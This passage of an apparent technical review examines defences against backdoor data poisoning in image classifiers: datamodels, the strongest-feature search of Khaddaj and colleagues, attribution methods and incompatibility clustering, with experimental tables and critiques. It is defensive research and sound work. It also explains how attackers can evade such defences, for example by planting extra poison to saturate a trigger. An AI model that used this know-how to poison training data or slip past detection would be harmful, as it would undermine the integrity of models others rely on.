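Khaddaj and colleagues expect it to be high for a rare breed of dog, where each new photograph helps the model a good deal, and low for sky or grass. If $p$ examples have the feature, the strengths add up to the total effect:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{p-1} s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(p) - g_\phi(0)$$

For a successful backdoor, the right-hand side is large, so the strength must be high for at least some values of $k$, but we cannot determine which ones from the sum.

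### The red square in 100,000 models

Khaddaj and colleagues measured this for the red-square attack on CIFAR-10, with its 500 poisoned images. They trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the poisoned dataset. For the attacks in their main experiments, they used ResNet-9, a small image network designed for fast training.

On images with the square, the margin rose steadily as the number of poisoned training images increased. On clean images it stayed flat, so the additional squares did not affect how well the model recognized them.

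Random halves cover only part of the curve. A half contains 250 poisoned images on average, with a standard deviation of about 11, so hardly any of the models can have trained on fewer than 200 or more than 300. The experiment therefore measures the strength around $k = 250$ and cannot measure the effect of the first 50 squares. It needs so many models because only a small fraction of them contribute to each average. About 3,600 of the 100,000 should have exactly 250 poisoned images, and about half of those leave out any particular poisoned image, so roughly 1,800 margins go into each average.

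Training one ResNet-9 took about 40 seconds. The researchers trained three at a time on each of 16 V100 GPUs, so they could train 100,000 in about a day. They repeated this for every attack they studied.

### Datamodels

Counting models in this way only works for someone who already knows which images have the feature. Datamodels make it possible to estimate the strength of any feature from one collection of trained models. A datamodel predicts the margin on one example $z$ by adding up a weight for each image in the training set:

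$$\mathbb{E}[f(z; S')] \approx w_{z,0} + \sum_{i \in S'} w_{z,i}$$

The weight $w_{z,i}$ estimates how much the presence of training image $i$ raises the margin on $z$. On CIFAR-10 every datamodel has 50,000 weights, one per training image. Ilyas and colleagues find them by training many networks on random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$, recording the margins on $z$, and minimising

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big(w_{z,0} + \sum_{i \in S_j} w_{z,i} - f(z; S_j)\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_{z,i}|$$

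The second term pushes most weights to zero, on the assumption that a prediction depends on relatively few training images. Without it, datamodels fitted to 300,000 networks were less accurate than those fitted to 10,000 networks with a well-chosen $\lambda$. The same networks are used for every $z$, so thousands of datamodels can be fitted without training more networks.

On clean CIFAR-10, a simple sum described the outcome of training well, even though training a network is a complicated process. The predicted margins for new random halves of the training set had a correlation of more than 0.99 with the actual margins, averaged over 100 models per half. Pooling many test images raises this correlation, because some of them are easy whatever the training set. A harder test was to remove between 10 and 1,280 specially chosen training images and predict the change in the margin. The rank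 correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.98, where 1 means that both put the changes in the same order.

Ilyas and colleagues also used datamodels to estimate how much a single prediction depends on a few training images. For about half of 300 test images, they estimated that removing 250 or fewer well-chosen training images would make the average model misclassify the test image. Mislabelling training images had a greater effect than removing them, and mislabelling 35 well-chosen images was enough to cause misclassification for half of the test set.

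### Strength as a difference between two averages

Khaddaj and colleagues prove in their Lemma 1 that one can calculate a feature's strength from the datamodel weights. Let $n$ be the number of training examples, $p$ the number with the feature, and $\alpha n$ the fixed size of the random subsets. The derivation has four steps:

1. Consider only the subsets with exactly $k$ feature examples. Such a subset contains any given feature example with probability $k/p$, and any given other example with probability $(\alpha n - k)/(n - p)$.
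2. The datamodel's average prediction for $z$ is therefore, apart from the constant $w_{z,0}$,

$$\frac{k}{p}\sum_{i \in \Phi(S)} w_{z,i} + \frac{\alpha n - k}{n-p}\sum_{i \notin \Phi(S)} w_{z,i}$$

3. Now increase $k$ by one. Since the size of the subset is fixed, the new feature example takes the place of an example without the feature. The first fraction rises by $1/p$, and the second falls by $1/(n-p)$.
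4. The prediction changes by the average weight on examples with the feature minus the average weight on examples without it. Averaging this over all $z$ with the feature gives the estimate:

$$s_\phi(\alpha p) \approx \frac{1}{p}\sum_{z \in \Phi(S)}\Big[\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i \in \Phi(S)} w_{z,i} - \frac{1}{n-p}\sum_{i \notin \Phi(S)} w_{z,i}\Big]$$

To illustrate the lemma, suppose the training examples A and B are poisoned and C, D, E and F are clean. The weight between A and B is 1.0, and all other weights are 0.1. To test A, we train on three of the other five examples. Without B, the predicted margin is $0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3$, and if B replaces one of the clean examples, it rises to $1.0 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2$. The gain is 0.9, which is the weight on B minus the average weight on the clean examples. Testing B gives the same result, so the strength of the trigger is 0.9.

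The definition of a feature allows any collection of images, so A and C also share a "feature". When we test A, adding C means leaving out one of B, D, E and F, whose average weight is 0.325, so the margin falls by 0.225. When we test C, adding A changes nothing. Averaging the two results gives this arbitrary feature a strength of about −0.11. A collection of images with nothing in common can therefore count as a feature without having positive strength.

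The formula in the lemma includes the weight of A on itself, but Ilyas and colleagues do not fit this weight, because they leave out every subset that contains the tested example. The example avoids this complication. If we set the weight to 0, the strength of the trigger would be $0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4$. With 500 poisoned examples, one missing weight makes almost no difference.

### How accurate the estimate is

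The lemma assumes that datamodels are accurate. For every $z$, the squared difference between the predicted and the expected margin, averaged over random subsets, must be at most $\varepsilon$. The error in the estimated strength is then at most

$$C\,\varepsilon^{1/2}\,n^{1/4}$$

where $C$ is a constant, provided that $\alpha$ is not too close to 0 or 1. The factor $n^{1/4}$ arises because the assumption covers the average over all subsets, while the strength depends only on those with particular values of $k$. Such subsets may make up as little as about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the total, and the squared error on them could be about $\sqrt{n}$ times the average.

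For 50,000 images, $n^{1/4}$ is about 15, which is large compared with the effect of a single example. If 500 poisoned images together raised the margin by 10, their average strength would be only 0.02. The bound is therefore of little practical use unless the datamodels are extremely accurate.

The experiments are more reassuring. For poisoned images, Khaddaj and colleagues found a strong linear correlation between the estimates and strengths measured directly by counting models. They found no noticeable correlation for clean images, probably because the trigger has almost no effect on them and only noise remains. The estimates and direct measurements come from the same trained models, so the comparison shows that the weights summarise those models well but does not independently replicate the result.

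### When half the data already teaches the trigger

To check the estimates for eight attacks, Khaddaj and colleagues scored every training image by its average datamodel weight on poisoned images minus its average weight on clean ones. Poisoned images should score higher. The researchers measured this with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. Calculating the scores requires the true list of poisoned images, so this tested the theory but did not yet provide a way to find poison.

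For seven attacks the AUROC was between 97.0% and 99.9%. For the eighth, a dirty-label attack with 5% poison, it was 60.9%. The researchers plotted this attack's margin on triggered images against the number of poisoned images in training, and the line was flat, so the measured strength was close to zero even though the attack succeeded 96% of the time. A random half of this dataset contains about 1,250 poisoned images, which was apparently enough to teach the model the trigger fully, so a few more made no difference.

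They then trained new models on random 30% subsets, each with about 750 poisoned images. The strength increased, and the AUROC rose to 99.34%.

For example, suppose the margin on triggered images rises evenly from −10 to 10 over the first 800 poisoned examples and then stays at 10. The strength is 0.025 up to 800 examples and zero afterwards. Models with about 1,250 poisoned examples are all on the flat part of the curve, while most models with about 750 are still on the rising part. The total effect of the poison is 20 in either case.

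The share of poison alone does not determine where the flat part begins. Another dirty-label attack also had 5% poison but used a different trigger, and its AUROC was 97.7% with random halves. The attack's success rate cannot explain the difference either, because this second attack succeeded 99% of the time when the model trained on the full dataset.

The strength of a feature therefore depends on how much data the experimenter leaves in. A value near zero can mean either that the model ignores the feature or that it has learned the feature so well that another example is redundant. The output function distinguishes these cases, because the margin is low in the first and high in the second. The same problem could arise with natural features. If a dataset has many photographs of deer with antlers, removing a few may have no effect, even if the model calls a frog with antlers a deer. To see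 how much the antlers matter, a researcher might have to remove most of these photographs.

Khaddaj and colleagues could diagnose the problem because they knew which images were poisoned. A defender without this knowledge would have to try several subset sizes and train a new collection of models for each. Ilyas and colleagues did this on clean data with subsets of 10%, 20%, 50% and 75%, and found that each size predicted some kinds of removal better than others.

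### Cheaper ways to estimate the effect of training data

Few people have the compute to train 100,000 models, especially large ones. Data attribution methods try to predict, from fewer trained models, how a model would change if certain training examples were missing. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) proposed a standard test for such methods, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). The tester draws random subsets of the training data, trains models on each, and calculates the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs. A score of 1 means that the method ranked the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means that it did no better than guessing.

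Park and colleagues' own method, TRAK, replaces the trained network with a linear approximation. Statisticians have long had a formula for how removing one example affects a linear model. TRAK compresses the quantities in this formula by random projection and averages the results over several networks. On CIFAR-10 and a language task, it could match datamodels with 100 to 1,000 times less computing time. Each network is trained on a different random subset, partly to deal with features that are highly redundant in the data, as a saturated trigger is.

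*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) is more accurate for small changes. It gives each training example a weight in the loss, normally 1, and works backwards through every training step to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the final model's loss on a test image. Removing an example means setting its weight to 0. When the researchers removed a random 1% of CIFAR-10, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96, while earlier methods reached about 0.25. Its predictions were worse when they removed 20%, because MAGIC extrapolates from a model trained on all the data.

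Part of this gap comes from the way the test treats randomness. MAGIC predicts how one particular model would change if every random choice in training stayed the same, whereas TRAK predicts the average over random choices. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show how much such noise can lower a score. If $\rho$ is the true (Pearson) correlation and the tester averages $R$ training runs per subset, the expected result is about

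$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the variance due to random training choices divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. On CIFAR-10 they estimate that $\lambda$ is typically 3.43. Even a perfect method would then score only about 0.77 with five runs per subset, and 0.48 with one.

MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training a model, and it has to repeat the calculation for each test image. Estimating a trigger's strength on 500 poisoned images would take the equivalent of 1,500 to 2,500 training runs, far fewer than 100,000. Calculating weights for all 50,000 training images would take more computation than Khaddaj and colleagues used.

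*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) introduces SPELL, which reduces this computation by measuring combinations of test images in a single backward pass. SPELL saves a lot of computation compared with MAGIC but loses much of the accuracy. On 500 CIFAR-10 test images, with 1% of the training data removed, SPELL scored 0.34 with 50 backward passes and 0.45 with 100, while MAGIC needed 500 passes and scored 0.91. With 5% removed, the scores were 0.27, 0.37 and 0.78, respectively.

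All these scores come from clean data, and saturation could make the methods less accurate on poisoned data. MAGIC measures the effect of a small change to the full dataset, where a trigger is most likely to be saturated. In the invented example above, it would give every poisoned image a weight near zero, although removing all of them would destroy the backdoor.

### Tests on poisoned data

In *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) tested several attribution methods on poisoned images. They poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 by adding a different 3-by-3 pattern for each class and relabelling the images as the next class on the list. For each of 100 triggered test images, they used every method to pick the 50 training images most responsible for the prediction. The correct answer was the 50 poisoned images with the same trigger.

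| Method | Share of the 50 poisoned images found |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.1% |
| TRAK | 0.9% |
| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | 5.8% |
| Similarity of internal representations | 98.5% |
| InfoLoss | 100% |

The researchers' own method, InfoLoss, uses a statistical approximation of the network to estimate how much less certain the prediction would be without a given group of training images.

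TRAK did no better than chance, possibly because of saturation. TRAK multiplies each training image's score by one minus the probability the model assigns to its label. When a model has learned a trigger thoroughly, this factor is close to zero for all the poisoned images. InfoLoss and the similarity measure do not use this factor. Tailor and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also gave each method only the final model, so TRAK could not average over networks trained on different subsets.

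The similarity measure's success shows that finding poisoned images is a different task from predicting the effect of removing them. Park and colleagues had found that such measures could not make meaningful predictions about retrained models. These measures can still find poisoned images because a model that relies on a trigger represents images containing it similarly.

*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) also tested removal and retraining, though in a language model, Qwen3-8B. Methods that compare gradients found between 11% and 22% of the poisoned examples, while random choice found about 10%. After the flagged examples were removed and the model was retrained, the backdoor still worked about 80% of the time. A similarity measure found 49% of the poisoned examples and lowered the success rate to 57% on average, but the results varied widely between runs.

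The CIFAR-10 test also gave the methods a triggered image to start from, which defenders don't have if they haven't yet seen an attack. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) applies attribution to seven image backdoors, using instead a set of trusted images that the model has not trained on. Datamodels need neither a triggered image nor trusted images, and Khaddaj and colleagues use them to search for poisoned images without knowing the trigger.

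## Finding poisoned examples as the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set, so a defender who does not know the trigger can search for the strongest feature. Their method needs only the datamodel weights, with no guess about the trigger's shape, size or colour, and it ranks all training images by how suspicious they are.

### The assumption

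Let $\phi_p$ be the trigger and $p$ the number of training images that contain it. The datamodels come from models trained on random subsets with a share $\alpha$ of the data, so a typical subset contains $\alpha p$ triggered images. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that there is some $\delta > 0$ such that, for every other feature $\phi$ with $p$ supporting images,

$$s_{\phi_p}(\alpha p) \ge \delta + s_\phi(\alpha p)$$

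For the red-square attack with random halves, the assumption is that going from 250 training images with squares to 251 raises the margin on images with squares by more than a 251st example would for images with any other property shared by 500 images.

The first argument that the backdoor trigger is the strongest feature relies on the attack's success. Since the poisoned images together raise the margin a great deal, the trigger's strength must be high at some number of poisoned images between 0 and $p$. But it may not be high at $\alpha p$, where the defender measures it, and even if it is, another feature may be stronger.

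The second argument addresses the possibility that some other feature is stronger than the trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues reason that such a feature would make a more effective trigger itself, and a defence would have no reason to flag the weaker one. In a blog post on the work, they say outright that a defence should then detect the stronger feature. This changes the aim somewhat, from finding what an attacker did to finding what an attacker could best exploit.

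### From strength to a block of weights

The datamodel weights for CIFAR-10 form a table $W$ with 50,000 rows and 50,000 columns, one column for each predicted image $z$. Let $V$ be a candidate set of $p$ images. By Lemma 1, the strength of the feature "belongs to $V$" is roughly the average weight inside the set minus the average weight outside it. Added up over the members of $V$, this is

$$\sum_{z \in V}\Big[\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i \in V} w_{z,i} - \frac{1}{n-p}\sum_{i \notin V} w_{z,i}\Big]$$

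Write $T_z$ for the sum of all the weights in column $z$. The weights outside $V$ are then $T_z$ minus the weights inside, and the bracket becomes

$$\frac{n}{p(n-p)}\Big[\sum_{i \in V} w_{z,i} - \frac{p}{n}T_z\Big]$$

The fraction in front is the same for every set of size $p$ and does not affect which set wins. What remains to maximise is

$$\sum_{z \in V}\sum_{i \in V} w_{z,i} - \frac{p}{n}\sum_{z \in V} T_z = v^\top\Big(W - \mathrm{diag}\big(\tfrac{p}{n}\mathbb{1}^\top W\big)\Big)v$$

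where $v$ has a 1 for each image in $V$ and a 0 for every other image. The first sum covers the block where the rows and columns of $V$ cross. The second is what $p$ randomly chosen images would contribute on average. Finding the strongest feature of a given size has become a search for the block with the largest corrected sum, which computer scientists call a maximum-sum submatrix.

In the six-example case from the previous section, A and B are poisoned and have a weight of 1.0 on each other, and all other weights between different images are 0.1. The formula also includes the weight of each image on itself. Suppose this is 1.0 for A and B and 0.1 for the clean images. Then $T_z$ is 2.4 for A and B and 0.6 for the others, and $p/n$ is 1/3:

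| Candidate pair | Sum of the block | Correction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (both poisoned) | 4.0 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| A and C (mixed) | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| C and D (both clean) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

The poisoned pair has the highest score by a wide margin. It still scores highest when each image's weight on itself is set to 0, with 1.07 against −0.43 for the mixed pair and −0.13 for the clean pair.

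### What Lemma 2 guarantees

Khaddaj and colleagues prove in their Lemma 2 that the poisoned set is the only maximiser if the trigger is the strongest feature by a margin of

$$\delta > 2pC\varepsilon^{1/2}n^{1/4}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the datamodels' mean squared error and $C$ is the constant from Lemma 1. The condition allows for an error of up to $pC\varepsilon^{1/2}n^{1/4}$ in each candidate's total, which could make the true winner look that much worse than it is and a rival that much better. The condition is stricter than necessary, because the $\delta$ in the assumption is a gap between averages, while these errors are totals over $p$ images. A gap of $2C\varepsilon^{1/2}n^{1/4}$ is enough.

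Even the weaker condition is very hard to meet. Any collection of images is the support of some function, so the rivals include the poisoned set with one image swapped for a clean one. If the poisoned images all support each other equally, that set is weaker than the real one by a fraction of only about $2/p$, which is 0.4% for 500 images. With an average strength of 0.02, $\delta$ could be at most 0.00008. If $C$ were 1, the datamodels would need a mean squared error below about $10^{-11}$.

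A list with 499 of the 500 poisoned images would serve a defender almost as well as the exact set. So the lemma explains why searching makes sense, but experiments have to justify using the search.

### The search

Solving the problem exactly is out of the question. The defender does not know $p$, and even for $p = 500$ there are more than $10^{1200}$ possible sets. The problem is NP-hard in general, and a commercial solver took several days on a simplified version. Khaddaj and colleagues use an approximation instead:

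1. Pick a size $k$ from the list 10, 20, 40 and so on, doubling up to 5,120.
2. Start with a random set of $k$ images.
3. Among all swaps of one image in the set for one outside it, make the swap that raises the corrected sum most. Repeat until no swap raises it.
4. Do this 1,000 times for each of the ten sizes, which gives 10,000 sets.
5. Score each training image by how often it appears in these sets, with less credit for appearing in a large one:

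$$s_i = \sum_k \frac{1}{k}\sum_{l=1}^{1000} v_i^{k,l}$$

6. Delete the 10% of images with the highest scores and train a new model on the rest.

Here $v_i^{k,l}$ is 1 if image $i$ is in the set from run $l$ at size $k$. Dividing by $k$ gives every size the same total influence. An image that appears only by chance scores about 0.2, and one in every set scores almost 200, half of which comes from the sets of ten. Small, tightly linked groups can therefore dominate the top of the ranking, whether or not they are poisoned.

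The six-example case also shows why one run is not enough. With self-weights of 0, a search that starts from C and D stops immediately, because replacing one of them with A lowers the result from −0.13 to −0.43. The search would have to swap both at once to reach the poisoned pair. A search that starts with A or B does reach it. When 1.5% of a dataset is poisoned, only about one in seven random sets of ten images contains a poisoned image, so many of the smallest searches start without one.

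### Results in eight settings

Khaddaj and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with four dirty-label and four clean-label attacks. Their triggers were a black pixel in the top left corner, a 3-by-3 black square in the same place, and a three-part trigger. Each poisoned training image received one part of the three-part trigger, and the test images received all three. The dirty-label attacks combined two triggers with two poison ratios. Two of the clean-label attacks first made the images harder to recognise, as Turner and colleagues had done.

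The AUROC in the table is for the blind search, which did not use the list of poisoned images. The other columns give percentage accuracy before and after the deletion.

| Setting | Attack | Poison ratio | AUROC | Clean images, before | Clean images, after | Triggered images, before | Triggered images, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dirty-label, first trigger | 1.5% | 94.3 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 19.9 | 85.1 |
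| 2 | Dirty-label, first trigger | 5% | 92.3 | 86.7 | 83.4 | 12.9 | 83.1 |
| 3 | Dirty-label, second trigger | 1.5% | 74.4 | 86.4 | 84.8 | 49.6 | 84.1 |
| 4 | Dirty-label, second trigger | 5% | 80.2 | 86.2 | 84.6 | 10.7 | 83.7 |
| 5 | Clean-label, images made harder | 1.5% | 93.4 | 86.9 | 83.8 | 75.6 | 83.7 |
| 6 | Clean-label, images made harder | 5% | 93.2 | 87.1 | 84.9 | 41.9 | 84.8 |
| 7 | Clean-label, simple | 5% | 91.1 | 87.0 | 84.2 | 71.7 | 84.0 |
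| 8 | Clean-label, simple | 10% | 95.5 | 86.9 | 84.8 | 52.1 | 84.7 |

After the deletion, the new models did almost as well on triggered images as on clean ones. Attack success rates fell from 16–99% to 3.6% or less in every setting, while accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. In setting 1, at most 750 images were poisoned, so at least 4,250 of the 5,000 deleted images were clean.

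The ratios for the clean-label attacks may refer to the target class instead of the whole training set. Setting 8 has a ratio of 10%, and 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set is 5,000 images, the whole target class. A model trained with every image in that class poisoned should misclassify the class whenever the trigger is absent, as Turner and colleagues found, but clean accuracy stayed at 87%.

The search was least accurate in settings 3 and 4. An AUROC of 74.4% in setting 3 means that at least 18% of the poisoned images were not deleted, even if all of those ranked below every clean image. By the same calculation, at least 14% were not deleted in setting 4. Both attacks still failed, presumably because too few poisoned images remained for the model to learn the trigger. If these two settings used the three-part trigger, that could explain the low AUROCs, because each part would form its own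 group of mutually supporting images and the search could find one group without the others.

### Comparison with four other defences

Khaddaj and colleagues ran four earlier defences on the same attacks. Activation Clustering, SPECTRE and spectral signatures look for outliers in a network's internal representations. Inverse self-paced learning, from *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (2021), repeatedly trains a model while discarding easier examples. The table gives the percentage accuracy on triggered images after each defence. There are no SPECTRE results for two settings.

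| Setting | Activation Clustering | SPECTRE | Spectral signatures | Inverse self-paced learning | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.7 | 20.2 | 31.0 | 86.2 | 85.1 |
| 2 | 12.9 | – | 13.6 | 85.8 | 83.1 |
| 3 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 78.2 | 85.6 | 84.1 |
| 4 | 10.8 | – | 13.3 | 85.2 | 83.7 |
| 5 | 82.8 | 80.7 | 85.4 | 85.9 | 83.7 |
| 6 | 51.1 | 51.2 | 85.6 | 86.1 | 84.8 |
| 7 | 73.3 | 77.0 | 82.7 | 82.3 | 84.0 |
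| 8 | 56.8 | 52.3 | 71.9 | 71.3 | 84.7 |

Inverse self-paced learning did about as well as the strongest-feature search in seven of the eight settings, slightly better in the first six and slightly worse in the seventh. In the eighth it did much worse, with 26% of attacks still succeeding, compared with 3.4% for the strongest-feature search. Inverse self-paced learning kept more clean accuracy in every setting, losing less than one point in each. Spectral signatures were competitive against three of the clean-label attacks but nearly useless against three of the dirty-label ones.

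The advantage of the strongest-feature search is therefore consistency, and much of that depends on one setting. The search also takes far more compute if a defender first has to train 100,000 models to estimate the datamodels.

### Did the experiments test the assumption?

Khaddaj and colleagues take the AUROC values from their earlier check, which used the true list of poisoned images, as evidence for their assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature. But those values compare one feature's effect across images, while the assumption is about how strong the trigger is relative to other features. A trigger could act only on poisoned images and still be weaker than some natural feature.

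The blind search comes closer to a test, because the trigger competes with everything else in the dataset. Its AUROC was lower in all the settings where both calculations used the same subset size, dropping from 98.0% to 74.4% in setting 3. Either some natural groups were stronger than the trigger, or the swaps stopped improving the sum before they reached the poisoned set. To find out which, one could calculate the corrected sum for the true poisoned set and compare it with the best sums the search found at that size.

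### Natural rivals

A group of clean near-duplicates could outrank the poisoned examples. Suppose C and D in the six-example case are almost identical photographs of an unusual airplane, and the weights within this pair are 1.5. Their corrected sum becomes 3.7, compared with 2.4 for the poisoned pair, so the search would rank the two harmless photographs first. The same could happen with a rare subclass whose members look alike.

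Khaddaj and colleagues first reply that one could restrict the features to a valid class, and they say their results would hold with minor changes. That would help if we knew which features were valid, but their search allows every subset of images.

Khaddaj and colleagues' second reply is that a stronger rival would make a better trigger. This works well for antlers, because if they were stronger than a planted square, an attacker could add them to pictures of frogs, and a defender would want to know. It works badly for a rare breed of dog, which they give as an example of a strong feature. Nobody can add a breed to a picture of a truck without adding a dog, and we can't infer from the breed's strength whether the dog would outweigh the truck, because that strength comes from photographs in which everything visible fits the label. In a mislabelled image of a frog with a red square, only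 the square fits the label, so a high margin there does show that the square can override the rest of the image.

Deleting the photographs of the breed would also damage the model, which needs them to recognise the breed. This may explain some of the loss in clean accuracy, although deleting any 5,000 images could lower it. Because the method deletes the top 10% of the ranking, it can still remove the poisoned images when a few hundred harmless ones rank above them.

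### Weak and saturated triggers

The method does not consistently do worse on weaker attacks. The weakest attack, in setting 5, succeeded 16% of the time, and the method reached an AUROC of 93.4%. The strongest, in setting 4, succeeded 99% of the time, and the AUROC was 80.2%. A trigger's success on new images is evidently different from its strength in the training set. A trigger may matter a great deal for classifying an airplane that someone has made hard to recognise, but still fail to change how the model classifies a clear picture of a horse.

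An attacker could also spread the effect over more images. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* calculates how large a trigger must be to work when a fraction $\pi$ of the data is poisoned. If the trigger is unrelated to the feature the network uses for its task, the required size is proportional to $\pi^{-1/2}$, so four times as many poisoned images allow a trigger half as large. If the trigger overlaps enough with that feature, the required size is proportional to $\pi^{-1/4}$, so halving it requires sixteen times as many. If more images produce the same total rise in the margin, each contributes less on average. This may not hide the trigger, because under the assumption it is compared only with equally common features, which could be weaker too.

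The size of a trigger in the image is a poor guide to its effect. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) analyses linear and closely related classifiers on simulated data and finds that attack success peaks at a finite trigger size. This is probably because a model classifies images with a very large trigger so easily that they hardly influence training any more. Experiments with ResNet-18, a deeper network, on CIFAR-10 showed the same behaviour. In the paper's theory, a trigger is most effective in the direction in which the clean data vary least, and such a trigger need not be conspicuous to a person.

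Saturation is a more serious problem than weakness. In setting 2, the trigger had almost no measurable strength with random halves of the data, and the 92.3% in the table comes from 30% subsets. Khaddaj and colleagues also deleted 20% of the data in this setting because they knew the setting contained more poison. A real defender would not know to change either number. Knowing the poison ratio would not be enough, since setting 4 had the same ratio and needed neither change. An attacker who expected the defender to use random halves could plant extra poisoned images to flatten the curve at that point.

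### Criticism and later evidence

Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) make the most direct criticism in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*. They tracked the loss during training for seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and found that models learned some kinds of poisoned images faster than clean ones and others more slowly. They take the strongest-feature assumption to mean that models learn poisoned images more easily, and conclude that it is unsuitable as a general basis for defence.

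That reading confuses how fast a model learns a trigger with how strong the trigger is. A trigger can be strong even if the model learns it late, and its strength can be close to zero even if the model has learned it thoroughly, as in setting 2. The finding is a good argument against defences that rely on how fast the loss falls, but it does not show that any of the seven triggers was weaker than a natural feature.

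Alex and colleagues also planted all seven triggers in CIFAR-10 at once, each with its own target class, and poisoned about 8% of the images. The model learned every trigger reasonably well and lost little clean accuracy. The assumption that a trigger is the strongest feature cannot hold for all seven, because two triggers with the same number of images cannot both be the strongest. The search might still find several, since it combines thousands of sets from different starting points, but Alex and colleagues did not test it. The six defences they did test left an average attack success rate of 64%. Their own defence, which compares how the loss changes during training with how it changes for 250 trusted images and discards 40% of the training set, reduced that rate to 8%.

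They also found that triggers can affect one another. On a dataset of German traffic signs, a single-pixel trigger failed completely when it was the only attack, but succeeded more than 90% of the time when the other attacks were present. A feature's strength therefore depends partly on the rest of the dataset, so a trigger that is harmless in one dataset may be dangerous in another.

No independent group appears to have published a replication of the eight experiments. *Towards machine learning models robust to adversarial examples and backdoor attacks* (Makelov, 2022) presents an earlier version of the framework, with preliminary evidence that it also works for tabular data and ensembles of decision trees. *How Data Drives ML Models Performance* (Khaddaj, 2025) still describes it as a framework for detecting and removing malicious examples. Makelov and Khaddaj both co-wrote the original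 work.

Datamodels would be hard to scale to larger datasets. Their table of weights has 2.5 billion entries for CIFAR-10 and would have more than a trillion for ImageNet. Khaddaj and colleagues suggest that other attribution methods, such as TRAK, could replace datamodels and avoid most of the training. Evidence on methods that need less computation is mixed. Tailor and colleagues' method found nearly all the poisoned images in their test, but it started from a triggered image. *Delta-Influence* (2024) reports that standard influence functions, which estimate the effect of removing single examples, fail to identify poisoned images accurately in deep networks.

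Real attacks may also use far less poison than Khaddaj and colleagues tested. Their lowest ratio was 1.5%, but they cite work showing that about 100 poisoned examples can be enough in a dataset collected from the web. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* tested a ratio of 0.1%, using a method that relies on trusted images. It used a rating that combines the fall in attack success with any loss of clean accuracy, where higher is better. The method scored 0.63 when it checked inputs one at a time and 0.70 when it examined them together, compared with 0.59 for the best competitor, so detection at that ratio is evidently still difficult.

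### Strong features without an attacker

All eight settings contained poisoned examples, and all the triggers were simple marks on CIFAR-10 images. Khaddaj and colleagues did not test the search on an unpoisoned dataset or on their own example of training images with hats added to cats. They report that the model trained on those images most often classified images containing hats as cats. The procedure ranks the images and deletes the top 10% whether or not anyone has tampered with them, so it cannot show that there was no attack.

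Cats in hats would be an especially useful test, because if the search ranked them near the top, it would do so whether an attacker or the photographers had added the hats. A high score means that a group of images influences the model unusually strongly. That may be reason enough to delete them, but it does not show that anyone planted them.

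## Other changes to the training set that separate triggers from features

The search for the strongest feature varies which examples the model trains on, but doesn't change the images or labels. A defender can also change or add to the data, for example by putting wrong labels on trusted photographs or by adding images of frogs with red squares, labelled "frog". Several defences rely on such changes affecting genuine features and triggers differently.

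### Does one part of the data help with another?

Training on some photographs of cats should make a model better at recognising other cats, but training on frog pictures with a red square and the label "airplane" should not help it with any picture that has no square. *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks*, by Jin, Sun and Rinard, builds a defence on this difference.

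To measure whether a set of images $T$ helps with another set $S$, they train a model on a random share $\alpha$ of the two sets combined and calculate its error rate $R$ on $S$:

$$\epsilon(S \mid T; \alpha) = \mathbb{E}_{S' \sim S \cup T}\big[R(\mathcal{A}(S'); S)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{A}(S')$ is the model that results from training on the sample $S'$. Write $\epsilon(S;\alpha)$ for the error when $T$ is empty. Then $T$ is compatible with $S$ if

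$$\epsilon(S \mid T; \alpha) \le \epsilon(S; \alpha)$$

and incompatible if the inequality points the other way. When the two errors are equal, both definitions apply, so images that make no difference at all also count as incompatible.

If clean and poisoned images are incompatible, a defender can separate them by looking for sets with a low error. Suppose a dataset has 900 clean and 100 poisoned images. Models trained on each kind alone have error rates of 8% on the clean images and 4% on the poisoned ones, while models trained on the mixture have error rates of 9% and 20%. The overall error of the mixture is then

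$$\frac{900 \times 0.09 + 100 \times 0.20}{1000} = 10.1\%$$

Both separate sets have a lower error than the mixture. A mixture's error is a weighted average of the errors on its two parts. If the parts are incompatible, the error on each part is at least as high as it would be for that part on its own. At least one part on its own therefore has an error no higher than the mixture's. Jin, Sun and Rinard conclude that the smallest set with the lowest possible error must be entirely clean or entirely poisoned. This conclusion requires every subset of the clean images to be incompatible with every subset of the poisoned ones, and vice versa.

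They cannot check all possible sets, so they use an approximation called inverse self-paced learning. Ordinary self-paced learning starts with easy examples and gradually adds harder ones. The inverse version starts with everything and shrinks:

1. Train a model briefly on a random quarter of the current set.
2. Calculate its loss on all the images that are still available, and smooth this with the losses from earlier rounds.
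3. Make the images with the lowest loss the new current set. Repeat with smaller and smaller sets until about 12% of the CIFAR-10 training images are left.
4. Put this group aside and start again on the rest, until there are eight groups.
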